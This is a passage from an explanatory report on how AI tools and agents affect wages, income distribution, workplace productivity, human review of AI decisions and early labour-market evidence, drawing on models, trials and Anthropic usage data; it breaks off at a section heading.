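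Partial automation can raise or lower wages, depending on its speed. In the model, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, nine times the business-as-usual rate. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse. These rates aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that capital would eventually earn 50 per cent a year before wear and tear. But they suggest that a government trying to raise wages should want a lot of automation, as long as it isn't too fast.

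A government could also wait to slow automation until it threatened wages. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who wants the highest wage growth leaves automation alone until year 14 and then holds it back. Wages keep rising, but the economy gives up a growing share of what it could produce, and eventually almost all of it.

Reserving some tasks for people has a similar effect. Korinek and Suh suggest that society may want human priests, judges and lawmakers even if machines could do their jobs. A law requiring a person's approval would also reserve a task, so this is the best economic case that keeping AI a tool would protect wages in general, even if it didn't protect particular jobs. The effect depends on how much work the law reserves, and a rule that people can satisfy by clicking "approve" might reserve very little. If people kept 10 per cent of tasks, wages would rise above their floor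 once capital had roughly doubled. If they kept 1 per cent, capital would first have to grow more than twentyfold.

Other assumptions lead to different results. If AI speeds up research, *A* rises and lifts even the lowest wage. If land or minerals limit growth, wages can eventually collapse even under slow automation. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top could earn more and more while everyone else's wages fall to the lowest level.

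### The Turing Trap and collaborative agents

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in a 2022 essay that workers whom machines can replace risk low wages and also lose bargaining power, both with employers and in politics. They then depend on whoever controls the machines and may have no way to change that. He called this the "Turing Trap", after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a person. If AI instead does things that people can't do, and people are still needed for the rest, they can insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson also thought that such AI would create more value, because copying human work only makes existing products cheaper. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, he believed that engineers, managers and governments had too much incentive to automate.

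In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) propose an engineering response to this complaint. They want "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can intervene before the work is finished. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produce finished programs that no engineer can read, leaving engineers little to check or improve. Lawyers and doctors are closer to that position, because there is no public store of the drafts and abandoned ideas behind a legal brief or a diagnosis. Developers would have to collect such records before they could train an agent to work in a way that a lawyer can follow.

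They also want agents quick enough to work with in real time. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, people would stop discussing things with them and start delegating.

This is a programme for better agents, though it is easily mistaken for a defence of Tool AI. Unger and Narayanan oppose the attempt to automate all human labour, but not agency, or even automation where it makes sense. Their agents might choose and carry out many steps by themselves, as long as a person could see and change those steps. This would not reassure someone who fears any capable agent.

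The programme could also help companies replace workers. Records of how experts work can train a replacement as easily as a partner, and Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting them for that purpose. An agent that is easy to check may let one person supervise ten of them, and a faster agent strengthens Gwern's argument about delay. Unger and Narayanan are relying on businesses to find that people and agents do better work together, which could well be true in law or medicine but is less likely in issuing refunds.

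### Who receives the income

In a tool economy, firms still need people, so a good part of income goes to wages, though the tools' owners may take much of the gain. In an agent economy that can do without people, nearly all income goes to the machines' owners. In Korinek and Suh's model, labour's share of income starts at 66 per cent. It would drop to 18 per cent if machines could suddenly do everything, then approach zero as capital grew.

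Capital dividends, which are regular payments from profits to the public, would change this comparison considerably. Suppose everyone earns the same wage, a public fund pays its capital income equally to everyone, and a tenth of the population owns the rest of the capital. The last three columns show the income of someone in the other nine-tenths if the fund owns none, a quarter or half of the capital. The figures are invented.

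| Economy | Output per person | Wages' share | No fund | Fund owns a quarter | Fund owns half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | £50,000 | 60% | £30,000 | £35,000 | £40,000 |
| With tools | £60,000 | 55% | £33,000 | £39,750 | £46,500 |
| With agents | £100,000 | 20% | £20,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |

Without a fund, most people are better off with tools, even though agents double the size of the economy. If a fund owns a quarter of the capital, they do about equally well with tools or agents. If it owns more, they should prefer agents, provided safety is not a concern. The calculation overstates the fund's payments because it assumes the fund reinvests none of its income. In Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy, people invest 56 per cent of output in capital.

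Senator Sanders has proposed a fund that would own half of the big AI companies. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts its value at $7 trillion and objects that these companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. At a payout of 4 per cent, a $7 trillion fund would give each American about $800 a year, which would not replace a wage. The fund would also miss any profits that went to the firms using AI rather than those making it.

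A government could instead tax profits and pay everyone a basic income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare this with other options by how much control each gives people over the capital. With a basic income, citizens have control only through their votes. A public fund also makes the state a shareholder, so it receives dividends wherever a company moves. "Universal basic capital" gives people their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them. At the extreme, people could hold switches that shut down some of the machines, much as workers can stop production by striking.

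The case for control, which is close to Brynjolfsson's, is that a government might stop paying people whose work nobody needs. Trammell and Ho find this too fatalistic, because rich countries already support large numbers of elderly and disabled people. They also note that people could use a basic income to buy shares, though many might save too little.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, would favour Tool AI over agents, turn the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, and use the gains to guarantee everyone a job. They prefer this to a basic income, which they worry would leave people without a purpose. It also makes sense to combine limits on agents with redistribution because workers can bargain for a share of the capital while firms still need them, but will have much less to offer if agents replace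 them first.

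## Workplace experiments with AI assistance

If some AI tools level expertise, as Acemoglu and colleagues expect, beginners should gain more from them than experts do. Companies, hospitals and courts have let researchers test this on people doing real or realistic work. The experiments measure whose work gets faster or better, but they provide little evidence about pay. A few also test whether the AI would have done as well alone.

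### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support workers at a large American software company, most of them based in the Philippines. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and the researchers compared workers who had it with workers who didn't. Managers decided who got it first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. However, 22 workers picked at random for an early pilot improved about as much as those who got the assistant in the main rollout.

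Workers with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour, about 2.3 instead of 2. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth got no faster overall, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Newcomers with the assistant were as productive after two months as other workers were after more than six. Some of this gain was probably real learning, since they kept part of it when the software broke down.

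Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support workers for four weeks in early 2024. Workers with the assistant identified customers' problems 7.9 per cent faster than those without it, but their chats were only 1.1 per cent shorter. Customers rated them slightly higher, yet were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The average effects are small partly because workers used the assistant's suggestions in fewer than a third of chats. Even if workers used them all the time, the estimated reduction in chat length would be only about 4 per cent.

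Weaker workers again gained the most, but this time the best fifth clearly did worse. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers got in touch again. They usually handled several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each one, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that already worked.

### Programmers

Experienced programmers at first worked more slowly with AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to bring 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose whether the programmers could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (plausible range 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards still believed it had cut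 it by 20 per cent.

METR, the research organisation that ran this trial, started another in August 2025 with newer AI, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI among the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial, and 4 per cent less among the 47 new ones (METR, 2026). Either result could be due to chance. Both probably understate the benefit, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

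According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the newer models probably speed programmers up considerably, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. It also no longer tests Tool AI, because some programmers now run several agents at once and do something else while they wait.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial gives good reason to distrust them. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in that trial had been.

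### Clinics and courts

In Kenya, clinical officers train for three years and often see patients without a doctor. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 103 of these officers at 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use an AI assistant that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes were more likely to find the diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when the officer had the assistant. The assistant cost four US cents a patient and did not make consultations noticeably longer.

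The effect on patients was much less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000. It could therefore have missed benefits like the one Michigan Public (2026) describes. An officer heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope and, with the assistant's help, sent an infant to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

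AI assistance has produced clearer gains in legal work. If a debt collector sues someone who doesn't respond, a court can rule for the collector by default. Staff attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each such case against more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases the court had approved and found that it should have rejected 4 per cent outright. They then built an assistant that makes a recommendation on each requirement and quotes the passages that support it. In an experiment with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster than those without it.

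The quotations probably matter, because they let a reviewer check a recommendation without reading the whole file. Worledge and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in a legal complaint saved 30 per cent of the time with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries saved no time. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes another trial, in which a reasoning model and a tool that looks up legal sources each improved the quality of work on most of the legal tasks tested.

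In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, summarised by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, GPT-4 improved management consultants' answers on tasks within its abilities but could make their answers worse on tasks beyond those abilities. Consultants can't always tell which kind of task they are facing.

### Whether the person improves on the AI

Most of these experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. A firm choosing between a tool and an agent also needs to know how the AI would do alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a firm should keep a person and an AI working together only if the pair does better than either would alone. In all six medical settings they re-examined, assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones but worse than the AI alone. On a programming benchmark designed for collaboration, the pair did better than either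 alone.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors difficult written cases of kidney disease. A doctor could name up to three diagnoses and was right if one of them was correct. The paper compares its results with a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways of working with AI:

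| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no clear benefit from giving doctors a language model, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors did.

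The kidney doctors lost much of the possible gain by turning down good advice. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor ended up with the right answer in only 85 of 178 cases. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and rated 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of cases, and the experts thought 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

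Somebody had already examined those patients and written up the relevant facts, so these figures don't show that a hospital could let the AI diagnose alone, even though the kidney doctors took about as long with it as without it. In the Kenyan infant's case, the officer had to hear the sound before the software could use it. Bentegeac and colleagues also mention a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinician experienced.

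Other kinds of work show a similar pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than 100 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person and an AI together did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that working together helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. If that still holds, better models will make it harder for people to add anything, at least on tasks where the AI has the same information they do.

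People can still know something useful that the AI doesn't. The same paper notes that using a statistical formula to combine separate human and AI judgements reliably beats either one alone. The trouble seems to start when a person sees the AI's answer and has to decide how much to trust it. A hospital could record the doctor's opinion first and use a formula to combine it with the AI's, but then the doctor would contribute to the decision without making it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a tool.

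The court assistant's design may suit people who want to make the decision themselves. Checking a quotation against a requirement is much easier than judging a diagnosis, and Worledge and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they could check it against the evidence.

Comparisons that cover quality, time and cost together are still hard to find. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams wrote a scientific paper with AI help while an automated system drafted one alone, but the researchers did not set out to compare their quality.

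### Accepting wrong advice

People also accept advice they should reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the study measures trust in a supposed AI and not the performance of a real one.

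The kidney doctors were much harder to mislead. Of their 69 initially correct answers, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. They had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably helped. They could also add the AI's diagnosis to their list without having to drop their own.

More information on the screen doesn't necessarily help people judge advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. They overruled between 35 and 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the display, and displays with more information didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Out of every 1,000 answers, they rejected 97 wrong ones and 208 right ones, so they were right at most 639 times, compared with 750 if they had accepted every answer.

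The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) were more cautious. They gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time, and missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from its help. But when AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled the teams more than 10 per cent of the time. A second AI opinion could therefore make a reviewer less careful when both AIs have made the same mistake.

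### When human review pays

The earlier comparison of a cautious firm and a fast one assumed that reviewers only remove mistakes. In these experiments they also add some, which changes the arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, *s* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, *L* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. The average gain from reviewing a case is:

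(*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*) × *L* − *r*

Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims. A wrong decision costs £200 and a six-minute review costs £4. Reviewers correct half of the AI's errors and spoil 1 per cent of its correct decisions. For every 1,000 claims:

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net result of reviewing every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 9 | £4,200 gain |
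| 5% | 25 | 9.5 | £900 loss |
| 1% | 5 | 9.9 | £4,980 loss |

Review pays for itself only when the AI gets more than about 6 per cent of claims wrong. Below about 2 per cent, the reviewers add more errors than they remove, so review would do harm even if it were free. This holds even when wrong decisions are expensive. If each one cost £2,000, reviewing claims with a 1 per cent error rate would lose £13,800.

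This treats all errors as equally costly, which real ones aren't. A reviewer who catches one disastrous payment may be worth having despite spoiling several trivial decisions. But an insurer would have to test whether its own reviewers do this.

Reviewing only the claims with the AI's lowest confidence ratings can work much better than reviewing them all. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and 35 of those errors are among the 200 claims with the lowest ratings. Reviewing only those 200 corrects 17.5 errors and adds fewer than two, for a gain of £2,370 after paying the reviewers, compared with a loss of £900 from reviewing all 1,000.

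Claims that are difficult for an AI may also be difficult for people, which is a weakness of this plan. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items about which an AI had low confidence. Even when they saw its two best answers, they adopted its wrong suggestions 61 per cent of the time and got only about a quarter of the items right. If the insurer's reviewers corrected only a quarter of the errors, the gain would shrink to £620, and it would disappear if they also made 3 per cent of the correct decisions wrong.

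### From one workplace to an economy

A support worker who solves 15 per cent more problems an hour needs 13 per cent less time to solve the same number. The company could cut jobs, answer customers sooner, or hire more beginners now that they learn faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell which it did, because they had no data on wages, hiring or the company's overall demand for workers. They also note that the company might later replace its support staff with a more powerful system.

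An experiment inside one firm is even less able to show how AI assistance affects prices. An insurer that processes claims more cheaply than its rivals can keep the savings as profit. If every insurer cuts its costs, competition may lower prices, and customers may then buy more insurance. As with the electricians and their cable strippers, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy, which the experiment can't measure.

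The models in these studies are also old by the time anyone reads the results. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. Alibaba's experiment ended in February 2024, and the first support assistant dates from 2020. Newer models should help an assisted worker do better, but the models should also do better working alone, and a firm can't learn from the old trials which effect is larger.

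In normal operation, a firm sees only the results of the arrangement it has chosen between people and AI. It can test the alternatives, but only by giving up some efficiency. Khosravi and Huo suggest repeating a random sample of tasks with the person alone and with the AI alone, and taking larger samples where the results are hardest to predict. The firm would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

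## What deployed systems and labour markets show

Records of AI use can show what firms choose when no researcher is providing the software, which experiments comparing workers with and without AI can't. Most of the detailed records come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits if people believe that Claude is transforming work. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited studies, warns that AI companies' data are insufficient by themselves, yet some of the most cited studies use no other data. Anthropic's records are still the best evidence on how much people delegate to AI, as long as the reader knows how Anthropic arrived at each number.

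### Handing over a task

For its Economic Index, Anthropic has an AI model sort conversations with Claude by how much the user contributes. A conversation counts as automated if the user gives an order ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections ("make it more casual"). It counts as augmented if the user and Claude work on the task together.

On Claude.ai, the chat service, the balance between automation and augmentation has hardly moved. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 45 per cent of conversations as automated and 52 per cent as augmented, whereas an earlier report had found automation slightly ahead. By February 2026 augmentation had reached 53 per cent, according to PPC Land. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude automate much more of their use. Anthropic classed 77 per cent of it as automated in September 2025. That share had dropped sharply by February,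 which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows were classified.

These numbers are a poor guide to whether AI is still a tool. Someone who asks for a translation and decides what to do with it is using AI as a tool, but the conversation counts as automation. A session in which an engineer argues with an agent for an hour while it edits hundreds of files may count as augmentation. Delegation can also grow without changing the chat figures if people move their most ambitious work from chat to an agent.

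The June 2026 edition of the index, by Anthropic (2026), also rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code, the company's agent for programming and other computer work, average 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat or in Cowork, a similar product for office work. About two thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more of the same tasks when they use Claude Code. To produce a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session takes a single prompt.

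A gap of 0.26 points remains when both products run the same model, Claude Sonnet. This fits the wrapper argument, since the surrounding software makes the same model more of an agent. But the transcript doesn't show what the user does after Claude finishes. One person might spend an hour rewriting that blog post in a word processor and another might publish it unread, and the classifier would give both sessions the same score.

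### From approving to watching

Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

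Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On Safin and Balta's scale, users move from approver to observer as they gain experience. Some of the trend may also reflect who stays in the sample, because people who dislike delegating are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

Most of these unattended stretches were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened a little as many new users arrived. Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

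Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who had made them. People made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80 per cent of execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is close to the division Reed and colleagues describe, in which the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means.

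Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, or 16 when Claude also did most of the planning. Users whom the model rated as experts got 12 actions per prompt and novices got five, so delegation isn't mainly a response to a lack of expertise. The study counts trivial and important decisions equally, and it leaves out sessions that run with no person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use.

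Anthropic can see much less of what agents do when other companies build them on Claude. In its February study, it examined 998,481 individual actions by such agents and judged that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones, even though the complex tasks had more to check.

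Sampling actions instead of firms can overstate how many firms supervise their agents. Suppose nine firms each run an agent that takes ten actions a day, and a tenth firm runs one that takes 910. If only the tenth firm keeps a person involved, 91 per cent of actions are supervised, although only one firm in ten supervises its agent. The data can also understate supervision, because Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the results later.

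### The agents on sale

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 leading agent products, drawn from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. To qualify, an agent had to be general-purpose, able to change things on a computer, and capable of at least three actions in a row without step-by-step instructions.

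The summary on the AI Agent Index website places the agents on the same five levels that Safin and Balta use, from operator (1) to observer (5):

| Type of agent | Number in the index | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications that can also act | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while someone designs the workflow, 3 to 5 once it runs |

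The last row is the most revealing because the same system can start as a tool and become an agent. An employee may plan a workflow carefully with an AI assistant and then leave the resulting system to process invoices all year.

Staufer and colleagues designed the index to exclude ordinary tools, so it cannot show how common agents are. They also did not test how the agents behave, and where customers can configure a product, they described the most capable version that someone could easily set up. Actual use may well be more cautious. For example, Claude Code, which is in the index, asks before acting by default. The index stops at the end of 2025, a long time ago for these products. Its findings on secrecy will probably stay accurate for longer. Developers had published nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and only four of the 30 agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent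 itself.

### Software

Delegation to AI has gone furthest in programming, which accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of other companies' agents. No other field made up more than a few per cent.

AI companies are the extreme case. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied how agents had changed work inside the company. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that the number of code changes per engineer rose to 5.1 times its December 2025 level. This does not show that the engineers became five times as useful, since an agent can make ten changes where one would do.

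Hours of work are not a much better measure. By August, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. They describe human attention as the bottleneck, as Gwern predicted. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, adds that about 80 per cent of the time in the agents' sessions was spent waiting for a person. Managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' work.

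The time agents spend waiting for a person may not be a strong reason to remove that person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, and an employee who takes an hour to choose the right project may be worth the wait.

The study has somewhat better evidence on output. The 192 engineers who adopted agents went on to produce much more code than the 74 who did not. Colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote. However, the engineers chose when to adopt, and those with a lot of code to write may have adopted sooner.

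Engineers have also handed the rewriting of whole programs to AI agents. Genewein and colleagues give the example of the conversion of Bun, which Anthropic has owned since December 2025. Such a project could save a lot of money. Suppose a team of six people who each cost $200,000 a year would need a year to rewrite a program. If one engineer directing agents could finish in three months, the firm would pay $50,000 for that engineer's time instead of $1.2 million for the team, and would save money as long as the AI cost less than $1.15 million.

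Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well. The old program already does what the new one should do, so engineers can run both and compare the results. A mistake does little harm before release, because nobody is using the new version yet. Someone who wants a product that doesn't exist has no earlier version to compare against, and people still make most of the planning decisions in ordinary sessions with agents.

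### Prediction without agency

Some of the clearest successes of AI involve no delegation. Since June 2025, the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models to predict how storms are likely to move. The models are trained on decades of weather records, and forecasters weigh their results alongside those of conventional models before issuing a forecast.

A better forecast is very valuable to a city deciding whether to evacuate, even if officials still give the order. Letting an AI agent give the order would save little time, by Amdahl's law, because officials can read a forecast in minutes, while moving people out of a city takes days.

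Protein structure is a similar case. Laboratories spent decades working out the shapes of roughly 200,000 proteins by experiment. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted more than 200 million, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers look up a predicted shape and then decide what to make and test.

In hurricane forecasting and protein structure prediction, developers had a fixed question and a large archive of correct answers to train on. Most office work has neither. These two cases therefore show that very valuable AI can remain a tool, but they don't show how a bank could run its customer service without AI agents.

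### A doctor's signature

The law can keep a person in charge even when software reads medical images very well. American federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. A hospital can use AI to mark suspicious areas, but the AI can't issue the report, and the doctor who signs it remains responsible for a missed cancer.

This protects the doctor's role in each decision, but not necessarily the amount of work for doctors. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, software assigned the riskiest images to two readers and the rest to one. A person still read every image, but the reading work fell by about 44 per cent, with no drop in the number of cancers found. If AI keeps improving and the rules don't change, radiologists could end up like the reviewers in the insurance example, signing off decisions they rarely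 improve.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If firms are delegating work to agents, junior staff should be affected first, because they tend to do the well-defined tasks that are easiest to hand over. The best-known evidence, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

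The Stanford team also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks. Young people did much better where AI mainly augmented workers. This is not strong support for keeping AI a tool, because the team took the two categories from Anthropic's index, which counts translating a document as automation. The result may reflect the difference between jobs made up of simple requests and jobs that need discussion, rather than between tools and agents.

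Critics suspect causes other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of them equally. But a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers before it cuts other staff, whether or not it uses AI. The fall also started when hardly any firms had built AI into their work.

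In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. That finding is compatible with job losses among young people in exposed jobs. If they made up 2 per cent of workers and a seventh of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by less than 0.3 per cent.

Later work has not settled the question of cause. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who work for Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. They estimated a 14 per cent relative fall in the hiring of young people into exposed occupations, but it was barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or changed career, and the survey may have recorded job changes inaccurately. Unemployment figures also exclude graduates who give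 up looking for work and return to university, so they can understate the problem. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that by late 2026 the Stanford researchers attributed most of the gap for young workers to weaker hiring and left open how much AI had caused.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with managers at 58 American companies that use Claude. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position, as Neely reports. Ten said they were hiring more, mostly to introduce the tools. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent after it set an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could now query its databases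 themselves with AI help, a use of AI much more like a tool than an agent.

According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose these companies for variety, not as a representative sample. Faisal also notes that contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to lose work. American employment figures would miss many of these contractors.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that junior people fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires, and from 21 to 14 per cent of its technical staff, while the company tripled in size. If the technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors would have doubled, even as a new graduate's chance of getting any particular opening shrank. A Chinese news report on the same study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), says that in April about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those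 in software engineering had hired fewer people because of AI.

Wider surveys and counts of employers disagree about jobs overall:

- In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 14 per cent of respondents said AI had shrunk their workforce and two thirds reported little or no change, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*. A year earlier, 32 per cent had expected it to shrink.
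- Employers had blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts by October, but labour data did not bear this out, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).
- Employment at the heaviest users of AI rose by about 10 per cent in their first two years of using it, according to Hale (2026), in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI. Employers have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, because investors prefer to hear about efficiency than about lost customers. Growing companies have more money to spend on AI and would probably have hired anyway. Even so, most of the evidence suggests that employers are dismissing few workers but recruiting fewer beginners, and that AI is one likely cause among several.

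### Productivity and labour's share

If delegation to AI were transforming the whole economy, growth in output per hour should eventually rise noticeably above its usual rate. In the United States, that rate has averaged about 2 per cent a year outside farming since the late 1940s.

One year's productivity growth can't show how much AI contributed, even if it is well above or below average, because output per hour also changes with the business cycle, investment in other equipment and the mix of industries. If AI raised output by 5 per cent in a tenth of all working hours, overall productivity would rise by only 0.5 per cent, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The data centre boom makes AI's effect even harder to isolate, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not it ever makes anyone else more productive.

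Labour's share of income is just as hard to interpret. The simplest American measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income. It counts none of the income of the self-employed as labour income, which is one reason it is lower than the 60 to 66 per cent that Korinek and his co-authors use in their models.

A falling share doesn't mean falling pay. If pay rises by 4 per cent and all income by 5 per cent, labour's share slips from 50 to 49.5 per cent. In the models described earlier, this happens when machines take over tasks, but it has other causes as well:

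- Demand for chips and data centres raises the profits of the companies that supply them, even if the AI replaces nobody.
- Gross income includes an allowance for equipment that wears out, and AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly.
- It also includes taxes on imports, so higher tariffs reduce labour's share without any change in technology.

Labour's share of income has also been drifting down since about 1970, long before AI agents were available. A better test would compare industries that delegate a lot of work to AI agents with similar ones that don't, and check whether output per hour and labour's share diverge after the agents are introduced.

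### How fast firms are delegating

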